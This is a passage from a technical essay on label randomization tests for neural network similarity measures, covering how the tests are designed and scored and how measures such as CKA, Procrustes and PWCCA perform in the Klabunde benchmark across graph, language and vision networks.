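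Averaging over positions makes the input explanation more plausible for Morcos and colleagues' first layer. Apart from border effects, a 3-by-3 filter's average response is a weighted sum of the image's average red, green and blue. Before the nonlinearity, averaging therefore reduces almost any first layer, trained or not, to the same three numbers per image, and CCA would match two such layers almost perfectly. The nonlinearity adds some information about contrast and edges.

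The weights provide evidence that does not depend on a similarity score. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) measures how strongly the first-layer filters respond to each principal component of small image patches. The response to component $i$, written $e_i$, is Maennel and colleagues' $\tau_i$ estimated from a finite set of filters. Chowers and Weiss call the list of all $e_i$ the energy profile and compare two networks by the correlation between their profiles. The table shows their results for VGG11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, a dataset of face photographs.

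| First layers compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, different seeds | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| True labels and starting weights | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| Random labels and starting weights | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Training on true labels and training on random labels both moved the profile far from its starting point, in almost the same direction. The similarity between the trained first layers is therefore partly learned and cannot be explained only by the layers passing on their inputs.

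But Morcos and colleagues' explanation seems to be wrong, at least for the first layer. Chowers and Weiss trained deep networks while keeping the first layer's random filters fixed, and these networks performed about as well as fully trained ones. Fully trained networks therefore learn first-layer features that they do not need.

Chowers and Weiss explain this with a simplified network that has one convolutional layer, no nonlinearity and an output that averages over positions. They assume that the labels do not correlate with any single principal component of the patches, and that different patches in an image do not correlate with one another. With very small starting weights and a small learning rate $\eta$, the profile after $t$ training steps is approximately

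$$e_i\propto\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i},$$

where $\lambda_i^2$ is the average squared size of component $i$ in the patches. The labels do not appear in the formula. Early in training, $e_i$ is roughly proportional to $\lambda_i$, so the filters respond most to the strongest components. For components that have had time to converge, $e_i$ is proportional to $1/\lambda_i$, which favours weaker ones. In between, the profile peaks at intermediate components. This matches the rise and fall that Maennel and colleagues observed without proving why it happens. The formula also fits real networks well, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 across several datasets.

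CKA can easily miss this kind of learning. Suppose patches vary only in brightness, with variance 100, and in one edge pattern, with variance 1. An untrained layer responds equally to both, so its activations have variances of 100 and 1 along these directions. Training then makes the layer's response to the edge pattern three times as strong, which raises the second variance to 9. The CKA between the layer before and after training is

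$$\frac{100\cdot100+1\cdot9}{\sqrt{(100^2+1^2)(100^2+9^2)}}\approx0.997 .$$

A network can therefore learn a lot and still have a high CKA with an untrained network. Both explanations for similar early layers can be true. The inputs can produce most of the score, while training on either true or random labels changes the layers in similar ways that barely affect the score.

These shared changes depend on the usual images and labels. Chowers and Weiss sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how strongly they contained the fifteenth of 27 patch components and divided them into ten equal classes, so the labels depended on something the first layer could respond to directly. The correlation between the profiles of networks trained on these labels and on random ones dropped to about zero. These networks would be a useful test of a similarity measure because their first layers differ in a known way. Linear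 CKA might still score them as very similar, since the fifteenth component accounts for little of the variation in natural images.

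## How a label randomization test is designed, scored and read

A label randomization test evaluates a similarity measure by applying it to networks trained on different labels. Morcos and colleagues also applied a similarity measure to such networks, but to study the networks rather than the measure. Klabunde and colleagues built the most detailed version of the test as Test 3 of their benchmark, using graph, language and vision networks.

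Researchers had already used random labels to check other tools for studying networks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image network's decision. They trained one network on true labels and another on random ones, then compared the highlighted pixels. If a method highlights much the same pixels for both networks, it probably doesn't show what either network learned about the labels.

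In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang studied probes, small classifiers trained to read a property such as part of speech from a language model's activations. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained a probe to predict it. If a probe does almost as well on the random labels, it may be getting parts of speech right by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang left the language model unchanged, whereas Adebayo and colleagues trained a new network on the random labels, as in a label randomization test.

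### The procedure

The test has five steps.

1. Choose several degrees of randomization, such as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training labels. Train five networks for each degree, with different random seeds and the same inputs.
2. Measure how accurately each network predicts the true labels of held-out inputs. Keep only groups whose accuracies are clearly separate.
3. Run the remaining networks on held-out inputs and record the last hidden layer.
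4. Compute the similarity score for every pair of networks.
5. Check whether within-group pairs score higher than between-group pairs.

Klabunde and colleagues chose the last hidden layer because the network's predictions come directly from it. Differences in accuracy between the groups are therefore evidence that their last hidden layers differ too. They are much weaker evidence of differences in an early layer, where networks trained on true and random labels may have learned the same features. Klabunde and colleagues suggest extending the test to other layers by training a classifier on each layer and checking that the classifier behaves like the full network.

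Each held-out input gives one row of the representation. In convolutional networks, the row is the activity averaged over all positions in the image. In the language models BERT and ALBERT, it is the activity at a special token that feeds the final classifier, and a second version of the test averages over all tokens instead. The number of rows ranges from under 1,000 to 10,000.

Memorizing networks are harder to recognize as a group on held-out inputs, because they can agree on the training images and still disagree on new ones, as Attri and Guth found. A measure could therefore detect the group on training inputs but not on held-out inputs, and be correct in both cases.

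### Which groups the benchmark compares

The accuracy check removed different groups in different domains.

| Networks | Share of labels randomized in the groups kept | Where the random labels came from |
|---|---|---|
| Graph networks | 0%, 25%, 100% | any existing class except the true one |
| BERT and ALBERT | 0%, 75%, 100% | five new classes |
| SmolLM2, a larger language model | 0%, 100% | five new classes |
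| Vision networks | 0%, 50%, 75% | any of the 100 existing classes |

Graph networks classify the nodes of a network, such as research papers linked by citations. Klabunde and colleagues dropped the 50% and 75% groups of graph networks because these networks, much like the 100% group, had learned hardly any relationship between the inputs and the true labels. For SmolLM2, the researchers kept two groups because they could not distinguish three by accuracy.

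According to the appendix, the vision test randomizes 0%, 50% or 75% of the labels, although the paper's main text describes a group with fully random labels in every domain. Even in the 75% group, an image keeps its true label about 26% of the time, because a quarter of the labels stay unchanged and a random draw occasionally picks the true class. Each wrong label has a probability of 0.75%, so the true label is about 34 times as common as any other. All three vision groups therefore had a real pattern to learn, and the test compares networks that learned it with different amounts of noise. Doing well on this test does not show that a measure can distinguish networks that generalize from networks that only memorize.

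Dropping groups with overlapping accuracies also makes the test easier, since the remaining groups differ more. This is reasonable for a first test of a measure, but a high result is then only weak evidence that the measure can detect small differences in training.

### How the random labels are drawn

How random labels are chosen affects what the networks can learn and what they have in common. For the graph networks, Klabunde and colleagues never drew the true class as a random label, so even a label from the 100% group carries a little information by ruling out one class. Two of the three graph datasets have seven classes. If these were equally common, each random label would carry $\log_2(7/6)\approx0.22$ bits, compared with 2.8 bits for a true label. A network that learned this pattern would predict the true class less often than chance.

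For the language models, random labels came from five new classes unrelated to the data. One of the two datasets, SST2, contains sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, so a network has to separate two classes when trained on the true labels and five when trained on fully random ones. The last hidden layer feeds the classifier directly, so it may need only one direction to separate two classes and up to four to separate five. A measure could then distinguish the groups of networks by the number of classes, without detecting any difference between generalizing and memorizing.

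New classes also make the accuracy check easier to pass. A network trained only on the five new labels will almost never output "positive" or "negative", so its accuracy on the true labels will be close to zero whether or not it has memorized anything. In the 75% group, the true label is still the most likely one for each sentence, at 25% against 15% for each new label. Drawing random labels from the existing classes, as in the vision test, keeps the number of classes the same.

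Tests also differ in whether the networks in a group share their random labels. Morcos and colleagues gave all five memorizing networks the same shuffled labels. In the graph test, each seed produced a different set of random labels, so no two networks in the 100% group had the same task. For language and vision, Klabunde and colleagues describe creating datasets with each degree of randomization, which suggests that the networks in a group shared their labels, but they do not say so.

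Two networks that memorize independent labels have no obvious reason to be alike. A simplified calculation shows what their CKA score depends on. Suppose each network's table of similarities between inputs is a sum of non-overlapping parts, like brightness and the difference between cats and dogs in the earlier example with four photographs.

- All networks share a part with squared Frobenius norm $s$, which comes from the inputs.
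- Generalizing networks also share a part with squared norm $c$, which comes from the true classes.
- Each memorizing network has a private part with squared norm $p$, which it shares with no other network.

The scores for two generalizing networks (TT), two memorizing networks (RR) and a mixed pair (TR) are then

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{TT}=1,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}_{RR}=\frac{s}{s+p},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}_{TR}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{(s+c)(s+p)}} .$$

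The memorizing pair scores higher than the mixed pair exactly when $c>p$. With $s=1$, $c=3$ and $p=1$, the memorizing pair scores 0.50 and the mixed pair 0.35, so the memorizing networks look like a group. Swapping $c$ and $p$ lowers the memorizing pair's score to 0.25 and leaves the mixed pair's at 0.35, so the memorizing networks no longer look like a group. They share only their response to the inputs in both cases, and whether they look like a group under CKA depends on how strong the class structure is in the *other* networks.

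Training networks to memorize the same random labels could add a component that their representations share. If this component has squared norm $q$ on the inputs tested, the networks' score rises to $(s+q)/(s+q+p)$. In the last hidden layer, $q$ should be above zero on training inputs, because the networks all have to produce the same labels, but it could be close to zero on held-out inputs. To test whether a measure detects shared memorized content, an experimenter can therefore train one group of networks on shared random labels and another on independent ones, and compare the two groups' scores on training inputs.

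### Checking that the networks memorized

Klabunde and colleagues checked their groups using accuracy on held-out data. A network that memorized its random labels should do badly on that data, but so should one that failed to fit them. Accuracy on the training inputs would distinguish the two.

SmolLM2 almost certainly did not memorize its random labels. It trained for 500 steps with 16 examples each, or 8,000 in total. SST2 has about 67,000 training sentences, and MNLI, the other language dataset, has about 393,000 sentence pairs. If training drew on the full datasets, it left out most of the labels and repeated few examples. A measure that separates the two SmolLM2 groups therefore distinguishes networks that learned a task from networks that briefly trained on noise.

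BERT and ALBERT trained for longer, but Klabunde and colleagues kept the version of each network that performed best on validation data. Memorizing random labels cannot improve validation performance except by luck, so they may have kept a version from before the network memorized the labels. The vision networks trained for 200 or 300 passes through the data, which makes memorization more plausible. *ReSi Benchmark Models (Vision -- Part 2)* (2024) provides the ImageNet-100 networks trained on randomized labels as a 17.3-gigabyte download, so other researchers can check whether the networks memorized the labels if they can also recover those labels.

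### Two ways to score a measure

The *conformity rate* compares pairs that have a network in common. Take a network $R$, another network $R'$ from its group, and a network $R^*$ from a different group. The measure $m$ gets this comparison right if

$$m(R,R^*)<m(R,R'),$$

where higher values mean more similar. For three groups of five, there are 15 choices of $R$, four of $R'$ and ten of $R^*$, so there are 600 comparisons, 200 for each group that $R$ can belong to. The conformity rate is the share that the measure gets right.

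Klabunde and colleagues note that the ratio of between-group to within-group pairs can bias this rate, so they also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which treats the measure as a detector of within-group pairs. A standard way to estimate AUPRC is to rank the pairs from most to least similar, calculate the precision at each within-group pair, and average these precisions. Precision is the share of pairs up to that point in the ranking that are within-group. The estimate equals 1 if all within-group pairs come first.

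Each group of five has ten pairs of its own and 50 pairs with members of the other two groups. If its own pairs all come immediately after $b$ of the 50 between-group pairs, its AUPRC is

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{k}{b+k},$$

which is 1 for $b=0$, about 0.17 for $b=25$ and about 0.10 for $b=50$.

Suppose similarity falls steadily as the labels become more random, so any network scores higher with a partner trained on truer labels. The true-label group's own pairs then rank first among its 60 pairs. The middle group's own pairs rank below its 25 pairs with the true-label group, and the most random group's own pairs rank last among its 60. The three AUPRC values are 1, 0.17 and 0.10, which average 0.42. The measure gets all 200 comparisons right for the first group, 100 for the second and none for the third, so the conformity rate is 0.50.

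The table shows this case and five others.

| Pattern of scores, three groups of five | AUPRC | Conformity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity falls steadily with randomization | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| The most random group's own pairs rank last, the other two groups separate perfectly | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| One group's own pairs rank between its pairs with the other two groups, which separate perfectly | 0.72 | 0.83 |
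| All three groups separate perfectly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pairs in random order, on average | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Every pair gets the same score | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Averaging AUPRC over the groups is an inference from the benchmark's published results, since the paper's description could also mean ranking all pairs in one list. The results repeatedly pair an AUPRC of 0.42 with a conformity rate of 0.50, 0.70 with 0.67, and 0.72 with 0.83, matching the first three rows. A single list would give about 0.72 instead of 0.70 in the second row. The results also include an AUPRC of 0.17 with a conformity rate of 0, which is expected when a measure gives every pair the same score. That AUPRC matches $30/180$, where 30 is the number of within-group pairs and the total counts each of the 75 between-group pairs twice, once for each of its groups. Counting them once would give $30/105\approx0.29$. Klabunde and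 colleagues have published the benchmark's code, which could confirm the calculation.

A conformity rate of 0.50 can come from random scores or from a perfectly regular decline in similarity as randomization increases. AUPRC distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.22 for random scores and 0.42 for the regular decline. Neither metric shows which networks scored as most alike. If similarity rose just as regularly with randomization, the memorizing networks would be the most alike, but both values would be the same as for the decline.

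AUPRC values also can't be compared between tests with different numbers of groups. The SmolLM2 test has only two groups, so each group has ten pairs within it and 25 with the other group. A steady decline gives an AUPRC of 0.59, random order gives 0.35 on average, and equal scores give 0.29. A measure that fails in the same way on both tests will get a higher AUPRC on SmolLM2 than on BERT.

### Reading the three averages

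For these reasons, it helps to look at the average scores of true-true, random-random and true-random pairs separately. The next table shows which conclusions each pattern of averages supports when all networks share their inputs and architecture. "Random" means fully random labels, and "high" and "low" are relative to the other averages or to an input-shuffling baseline.

| True-true | Random-random | True-random | What the pattern supports | Rival explanation |
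|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The labels changed the representations in a way the measure detects | The groups differ in one simple property, such as the size of their activations or the number of classes |
| High | Low | Low | True labels lead networks to shared features, and each memorizing network fits its labels in its own way | The measure misses what memorizing networks share, or generalizing networks stayed closer to a shared starting point |
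| High | High | High | Networks learn similar features whatever the labels | The inputs or the architecture produce the similarity |
| Low | Low | Low | Each network learns different features | The measure is too sensitive to differences that come from the starting weights |
| Low | High | In between | Memorizing networks have more in common than generalizing ones | Memorizing networks barely changed in training, or have a higher chance score |

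Morcos and colleagues found the second pattern in later layers. A measure with this pattern does poorly in the benchmark because it doesn't score the networks in the random group as similar, but they may in fact be dissimilar. A perfect AUPRC still requires a measure to score memorizing networks as similar, which favours measures that respond to general signs of memorization, such as how widely the activations spread.

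A shared starting point can produce the second pattern in pretrained networks. Klabunde and colleagues started all their ALBERT networks from one pretrained model and their SmolLM2 networks from another. Goerttler and Obermayer found that training on random labels changed a pretrained network more than training on true labels did. If the same happens in these networks, the true-label networks will stay closer to the pretrained model and therefore to one another, even if training on true labels added nothing new. Starting each network from a different pretrained model reduces this problem. The benchmark does this for BERT, which is available in 25 copies pretrained with different seeds. The experimenter would also need to use each copy in only one group, because sharing copies between groups could raise the scores of some between-group pairs.

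For the third pattern, a comparison with untrained networks can help decide between the two explanations. A measure with this pattern gets a low AUPRC under either explanation.

### Can chance separate the groups?

Chance CKA can differ between groups of equally wide networks, because its average, $\sqrt{r_Xr_Y}/(n-1)$, depends on the effective dimensions $r_X$ and $r_Y$. Suppose the last hidden layer has an effective dimension of 10 after training on true labels and 90 after training on random ones. SST2's validation set has 872 sentences, so the chance scores are

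$$\frac{10}{871}\approx0.01,\qquad \frac{\sqrt{10\cdot90}}{871}\approx0.03,\qquad \frac{90}{871}\approx0.10$$

for true-true, true-random and random-random pairs. These made-up dimensions reproduce the last pattern in the table, although the networks have nothing in common.

The chance CKA score for a pair with one network from each group is the geometric mean of the chance scores for the two within-group pairs, so it always lies between them. Differences in effective dimension can therefore make the networks in one group look similar to each other, but chance CKA alone cannot put both within-group averages above the between-group average. If a test of CKA puts both clearly above it, the networks' responses to the same inputs must contribute to the result.

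A statistic that reduces each network to one number can produce the first pattern without comparing those responses. Suppose the mean activation vector has a length of about 2 in every generalizing network and about 5 in every memorizing one. The difference in length is close to 0 within each group and about 3 between groups, so this statistic scores a perfect 1.00 on both scoring rules. This result shows that the labels affected training, but two networks with completely different features could have mean vectors of the same length.

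To help identify this kind of success, the analyst shuffles the rows of each network's representation independently and scores all the pairs again. The results for a one-number statistic don't change, because it does not depend on row order. CKA gives only the scores expected by chance. If a measure's AUPRC stays high after shuffling, the measure can separate the groups without using information about which responses belong to the same input, so passing the test is weak evidence that it detects shared features.

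### What the scoring leaves out

Both scoring rules use only the order of the scores. A measure that gives 0.99 to every true-true pair, 0.98 to every random-random pair and 0.97 to every mixed pair gets a perfect result. Someone who then got 0.97 for two unfamiliar networks might conclude that the networks had learned the same features, although in the test 0.97 was the score for networks trained on different kinds of labels. The test shows whether a measure ranks pairs correctly when the inputs and architecture are the same. To interpret a single score, an analyst would also need to know how far apart the groups' scores were, and that gap may change with the inputs, the layer or the architecture.

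The number of networks is also small. Each network appears in 14 of the pairs, so one unusual network can affect many of the 600 comparisons, and treating them as independent would exaggerate the evidence. A better check is to reassign the networks to groups at random and recalculate the AUPRC. There are 126,126 ways to divide 15 networks into three groups of five, so an arbitrary grouping is very unlikely to give a perfect result. There are only 126 ways to divide ten networks into two groups of five. If only the correct division gives a perfect AUPRC, the chance of picking it at random is about 0.8%. That is fairly strong evidence if the analyst tried one measure, but weaker if they tried 24.

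## Which measures pass the label randomization test

No similarity measure passes the label randomization test in every setting. Klabunde and colleagues ran 24 measures on 30 combinations of architecture and dataset, of which ten used graph networks, six used language models and fourteen used vision networks. They set no pass mark, but an AUPRC of 0.90 is a reasonable one. By that standard, the most successful measure passes in 20 of the 30 settings, and it is sensitive to the overall size of the activations. Orthogonal Procrustes passes in eight settings and RSA in six. The difference in the length of the mean activation vector, which does not measure features, passes in nine.

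### Results in five settings

The table gives the AUPRC in five settings with three groups of networks each. GCN is a graph convolutional network, and Cora and OGBN-Arxiv are citation networks of research papers. A measure that ranks pairs at random gets 0.22 on average. The table leaves out two other versions of Procrustes. One reorders neurons instead of rotating the representation, and the other, discussed later, keeps the size of the activations.

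| Measure | What it compares | GCN, Cora | GCN, OGBN-Arxiv | BERT, SST2 | ResNet18, ImageNet-100 | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | correlated directions, weighted | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| SVCCA | correlated directions, without low-variance ones | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Linear regression | how well one representation predicts the other | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
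| Orthogonal Procrustes, angular shape metric | fit after the best rotation, at equal size | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Aligned cosine | angle between responses to each input after rotation | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Hard correlation match | neurons paired one to one | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Soft correlation match | neurons paired with one or more others | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
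| Linear CKA | tables of dot products | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Distance correlation | centred tables of distances | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| RSA | rank order of similarities | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Table difference | size of the gap between two distance tables | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Eigenspace overlap | which directions are present, at any strength | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
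| GULP | predictions of linear models built on each | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Neighbour overlap | ten nearest neighbours | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Rank similarity | shared neighbours and their order | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Second-order cosine | similarities to nearest neighbours | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Intrinsic distance (IMD) | overall shape of each neighbour graph | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
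| Topology divergence (RTD) | how clusters of inputs merge | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Concentricity difference | average cosine with the mean vector | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Magnitude difference | length of the mean vector | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uniformity difference | how evenly responses spread out | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

Orthogonal Procrustes and the angular shape metric share a row because they rank pairs identically. For matrices with norm 1, the squared Procrustes distance is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angular shape metric.

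How well CKA does on this test depends heavily on the dataset and the network. With ResNet18, it separates the three groups perfectly on ImageNet-100, but its AUPRC is only 0.45 on CIFAR-100, although both tests use the same architecture and the same degrees of randomization. On CIFAR-100 alone, its AUPRC ranges from 0.42 for ViT-L/32, a large vision transformer, to 1.00 for VGG19, a convolutional network.

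Scores also depend on which activations are compared. For ALBERT on MNLI, CKA scores 0.84 on the special token, which is the classifier's only input, and 0.43 on the average over all tokens. Orthogonal Procrustes falls from 0.97 to 0.64. Training probably concentrates the effect of the labels in the special token because the classifier uses no other.

Some settings hardly distinguish between measures. For SmolLM2 on MNLI, 22 of the 24 measures reach 1.00, including PWCCA, which gets 0.27 for BERT on SST2. This test has only two groups, at opposite extremes of randomization, so a measure needs very little sensitivity to separate them.

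At the other extreme, every measure has an AUPRC between 0.18 and 0.29 on Cora for P-GNN, a graph network that takes account of each node's position. Results are nearly as poor on Flickr for GAT, an attention-based graph network, with no AUPRC above 0.40. Yet Klabunde and colleagues report that the groups had clearly separate accuracies on true labels, so the networks did behave differently. All 24 measures are unlikely to share one flaw. Differences between random seeds may instead have been larger than the effect of the labels in these last hidden layers.

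The benchmark's general advice doesn't apply to this test. Klabunde and colleagues recommend neighbour measures for graphs, CKA or distance correlation for language models, and neighbour overlap for vision, based on rankings across all six of their tests. On label randomization with special-token or final-token activations, a version of Procrustes that keeps the size of the activations does at least as well as CKA in all six language settings. On the graph dataset OGBN-Arxiv, CKA gets 1.00 with all three architectures, while neighbour overlap gets 0.83, 0.43 and 0.78.

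### Why CKA passes on one citation network and fails on another

The contrast between Cora and OGBN-Arxiv may come from the networks rather than from CKA. Cora's standard training set has 140 labelled papers, and OGBN-Arxiv's has about 91,000. A small graph network can easily memorize 140 random labels. Each seed used different random labels, so two networks that memorized their labels on Cora were unlikely to end up alike.

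Fitting 91,000 random labels is much harder for a network with three layers and 256 neurons per hidden layer. If the OGBN-Arxiv networks failed to fit them, they may have learned very little, and such networks can still resemble one another because they share inputs and architecture. CKA would then group them together and get a perfect result for telling trained networks from barely trained ones. The networks' accuracy on the training labels would help show whether this happened.

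A similar difference could contribute to the results for ResNet18, since CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and ImageNet-100 has about 1,300. But it can't fully explain them, because CKA perfectly separated the VGG19 groups, which were trained on the same CIFAR-100 images.

### Low scores from measures that respond to the labels

Many of the low scores follow a pattern. When similarity falls steadily as more labels are randomized, a measure gets an AUPRC near 0.42 and a conformity rate near 0.50, and this pair of values appears across the benchmark. CKA gets 0.42 and 0.51 for two of the four architectures on Cora. Orthogonal Procrustes and neighbour overlap get 0.42 and 0.50 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. For the vision transformer ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-100, at least six measures get exactly 0.42 and 0.50, including RSA, SVCCA and distance correlation.

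A simple model explains why the pattern is so common. Suppose every network's table of similarities between inputs has one part in common with all the others, such as the true classes, and a private part that no other network shares. Let $a_i$ be the cosine between network $i$'s table and the common part. If the private parts are perpendicular to one another and to the common part, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(i,j)=a_i a_j .$$

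Label noise adds private content, so $a_i$ falls as randomization increases. The scores below use $a=0.9$ for true labels, 0.7 for the middle group and 0.5 for the most random group.

| | True labels | Middle group | Most random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Middle group | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Most random group | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Two networks from the most random group score 0.25 with each other, lower than either scores with any other network. Two networks from the middle group score lower with each other than with the true-label group, but higher than with the most random group. This ordering gives an AUPRC of 0.42 and a conformity rate of 0.50 for any three decreasing values of $a$. CKA would be varying perfectly regularly with label noise, and an analyst could sort the networks by noise level from their scores with the true-label group. It fails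 only because the test requires noisy networks to resemble one another.

CKA's result for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 is slightly different, with an AUPRC of 0.45 and a conformity rate of 0.66. Raising the last entry in the table from 0.25 to 0.40 nearly reproduces this result, giving 0.45 and 0.67. Pairs within the most random group then rank above pairs between that group and the middle group, but still below pairs between it and the true-label group. This would mean that the most random networks share a little beyond what they share with all the networks, but not enough for CKA to distinguish them as a group.

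The published results don't include the average scores for each kind of pair, so we can only infer whether similarity rises or falls with randomization. A steady rise would give the same two values. A fall seems more likely, since Morcos and colleagues found that, in the later layers, memorizing networks were no more similar to one another than to generalizing ones. If that is also true of these networks, their low scores are accurate.

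For ViT-B/32, the fall could also come from a shared starting point. All the networks with this architecture started from the same pretrained encoder, and the true-label networks may have stayed closer to it.

But a low score can come from the measure rather than the networks. PWCCA and GULP both give 1.00 for the same ViT-B/32 networks for which RSA and distance correlation give 0.42. PWCCA and GULP compare two networks' responses to the same inputs and largely ignore how much variance each direction has. The noisy networks may therefore share something in their low-variance directions, which measures that follow variance would mostly miss.

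A measure with middling scores can also separate some of the groups perfectly. Orthogonal Procrustes scores 0.72 and 0.83 for ResNet18 on ImageNet-100, which is consistent with perfect separation of two groups but not the third. In that case, it would rate models in the third group as more similar to each other than to models in one of the other groups, but less similar to each other than to models in the remaining group.

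One odd network can also lower many scores at once. For ViT-L/32 on ImageNet-100, at least twelve measures get an AUPRC of 0.89 and a conformity rate of 0.89. This could happen if two groups separate perfectly and the third contains one network that is unlike all the others. Six of the third group's ten pairs would still rank first, while the four pairs with the odd network would rank near the bottom. The third group's AUPRC would then be about 0.66 or 0.67, and the average over the three groups would be 0.89. The conformity rate would be between 0.87 and 0.93. If this is what happened, these measures failed the test because of a single training run.

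### Low scores from too few inputs

Some measures fail because they have too few inputs to work with. BERT's last layer has 768 neurons, and the test on SST2 uses 872 sentences. After centring, each neuron's responses form a vector in a space of 871 dimensions. If all 768 directions carry some activity, each network's responses span a 768-dimensional subspace of that space, and two such subspaces must overlap in at least

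$$768+768-871=665$$

dimensions. At least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations therefore equal 1 whatever the networks learned. The few that remain have to distinguish the groups.

The measures that depend on these subspaces do badly for BERT on SST2: PWCCA gets 0.27, GULP 0.28, eigenspace overlap 0.36 and linear regression 0.40. On MNLI, which provides about 9,800 sentence pairs, the same four measures get 0.65, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.57 for BERT. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the number of inputs may not explain all of the improvement. The contrast is sharper for SmolLM2, whose 2,048 neurons outnumber the sentences in SST2. On SST2, PWCCA and GULP break down numerically and return no score, while eigenspace overlap gets 0.59 and linear regression 0.54. On MNLI, all four get 1.00.

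More inputs would not be enough for these measures to pass in every case. On OGBN-Arxiv, with 10,000 papers as inputs and only 256 neurons, PWCCA still scores 0.24 for the GCN, while CKA scores 1.00. The labels there seem to affect mainly how strongly the network represents each direction, which changes CKA but has little effect on PWCCA.

The uniformity statistic has its own numerical problem. It is the logarithm of the average of $e^{-2\|R_i-R_j\|^2}$ over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. If two responses are a distance of 5 apart, their term is $e^{-50}$, or about $2\times10^{-22}$. When all the distances between different inputs are this large, only the self-pairs matter, and the statistic equals $\log(1/n)$ for every network, which is about −8.5 for the 5,000 images from ImageNet-100. The difference between any two networks is then zero, which would explain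 why uniformity difference gets an AUPRC of 0.17 and a conformity rate of 0 for ResNet101 and both vision transformers. These scores reflect the scale of the activations and the limits of computer arithmetic, so they can't be used to judge how the labels affected the networks.

### High scores without shared features

Passing the test doesn't require a measure to detect features, because three of the benchmark's measures reduce each network to one number and often pass. Magnitude difference gets 1.00 for ResNet18 on both image datasets. Concentricity difference gets 0.96 for BERT on SST2 and 1.00 on MNLI. In six of the seven ImageNet-100 settings, at least one of the three statistics reaches 0.96 or more. (Choosing the best of three afterwards flatters them, and none of them is reliable alone. Magnitude difference gets 0.20 for the GCN on Cora.)

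IMD passes in eleven settings and doesn't pair the networks' responses to the same inputs either. It connects each input to its nearest neighbours, summarizes the shape of the resulting graph as a curve, and compares the two networks' curves. The curve doesn't record which input is which, so shuffling the rows of one representation leaves the score unchanged, apart from any error in approximating the curve. On Cora, IMD scores 0.97 for GraphSAGE, another graph network, while CKA scores 0.42. The groups' graphs evidently differ in overall shape there, but two networks could have graphs of the same shape and still treat entirely different papers as similar.

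Klabunde and colleagues take the BERT result as a sign that concentricity reflects how far a network was trained to memorize. Concentricity may instead reflect how little the network learned. For a network trained only on random labels, the best prediction for any new sentence is an equal probability for each of the five labels. Its last layer doesn't have to separate new sentences to make that prediction, so its responses to them may all lie close to their mean, which raises concentricity. These networks may also have been saved before they had memorized much.

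Activation size can also help ordinary similarity measures. The table difference, which has the most passes in the benchmark (20), subtracts one network's table of distances from the other's and takes the norm. It doesn't rescale the tables first, so larger activations produce larger distances throughout. If activation size differs between the groups, this measure can separate them even when the pattern of distances is the same.

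The Procrustes size-and-shape distance makes the effect of size easier to see, because it differs from orthogonal Procrustes only in skipping the step that scales both matrices to norm 1. For BERT on SST2, skipping that step raises the AUPRC from 0.49 to 0.86. For ResNet101 on ImageNet-100, it lowers the AUPRC from 1.00 to 0.71. Both effects follow from the formula. If two centred representations have norms $r$ and $s$, and $c$ is their cosine after the best rotation, the distance is

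$$d=\sqrt{r^2+s^2-2rsc}.$$

Suppose one group of networks has norm 1, another has norm 5, and $c$ is the same for every pair. With $c=0.9$, the distance is 0.45 within the first group, 2.24 within the second and 4.12 between them, so the groups separate perfectly because of their norms alone. With $c=0.5$, the second group fails because its large activations put its own members 5.00 apart, which is more than the distance of 4.58 between the groups.

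Klabunde and colleagues suggest that when scaling makes a measure perform worse, the size of the activations may carry meaning. That could be true, since a network's confidence often depends on their size. But a difference in size should not count as evidence about whether two networks share features. The benchmark doesn't include the row-shuffling control that would show how much properties like size help a measure pass the test.

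CKA's passes are better evidence. CKA subtracts the mean and divides out the overall size, so neither magnitude nor scale can produce a pass, and chance similarity can't produce one alone. So when CKA scores 1.00 for ResNet18 on ImageNet-100, it must be using the networks' responses to the same images. But it detected an effect of label noise on networks that had all learned something from true labels, since about a quarter of the images kept their true labels even in the noisiest group.

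### The benchmark's limits and later work

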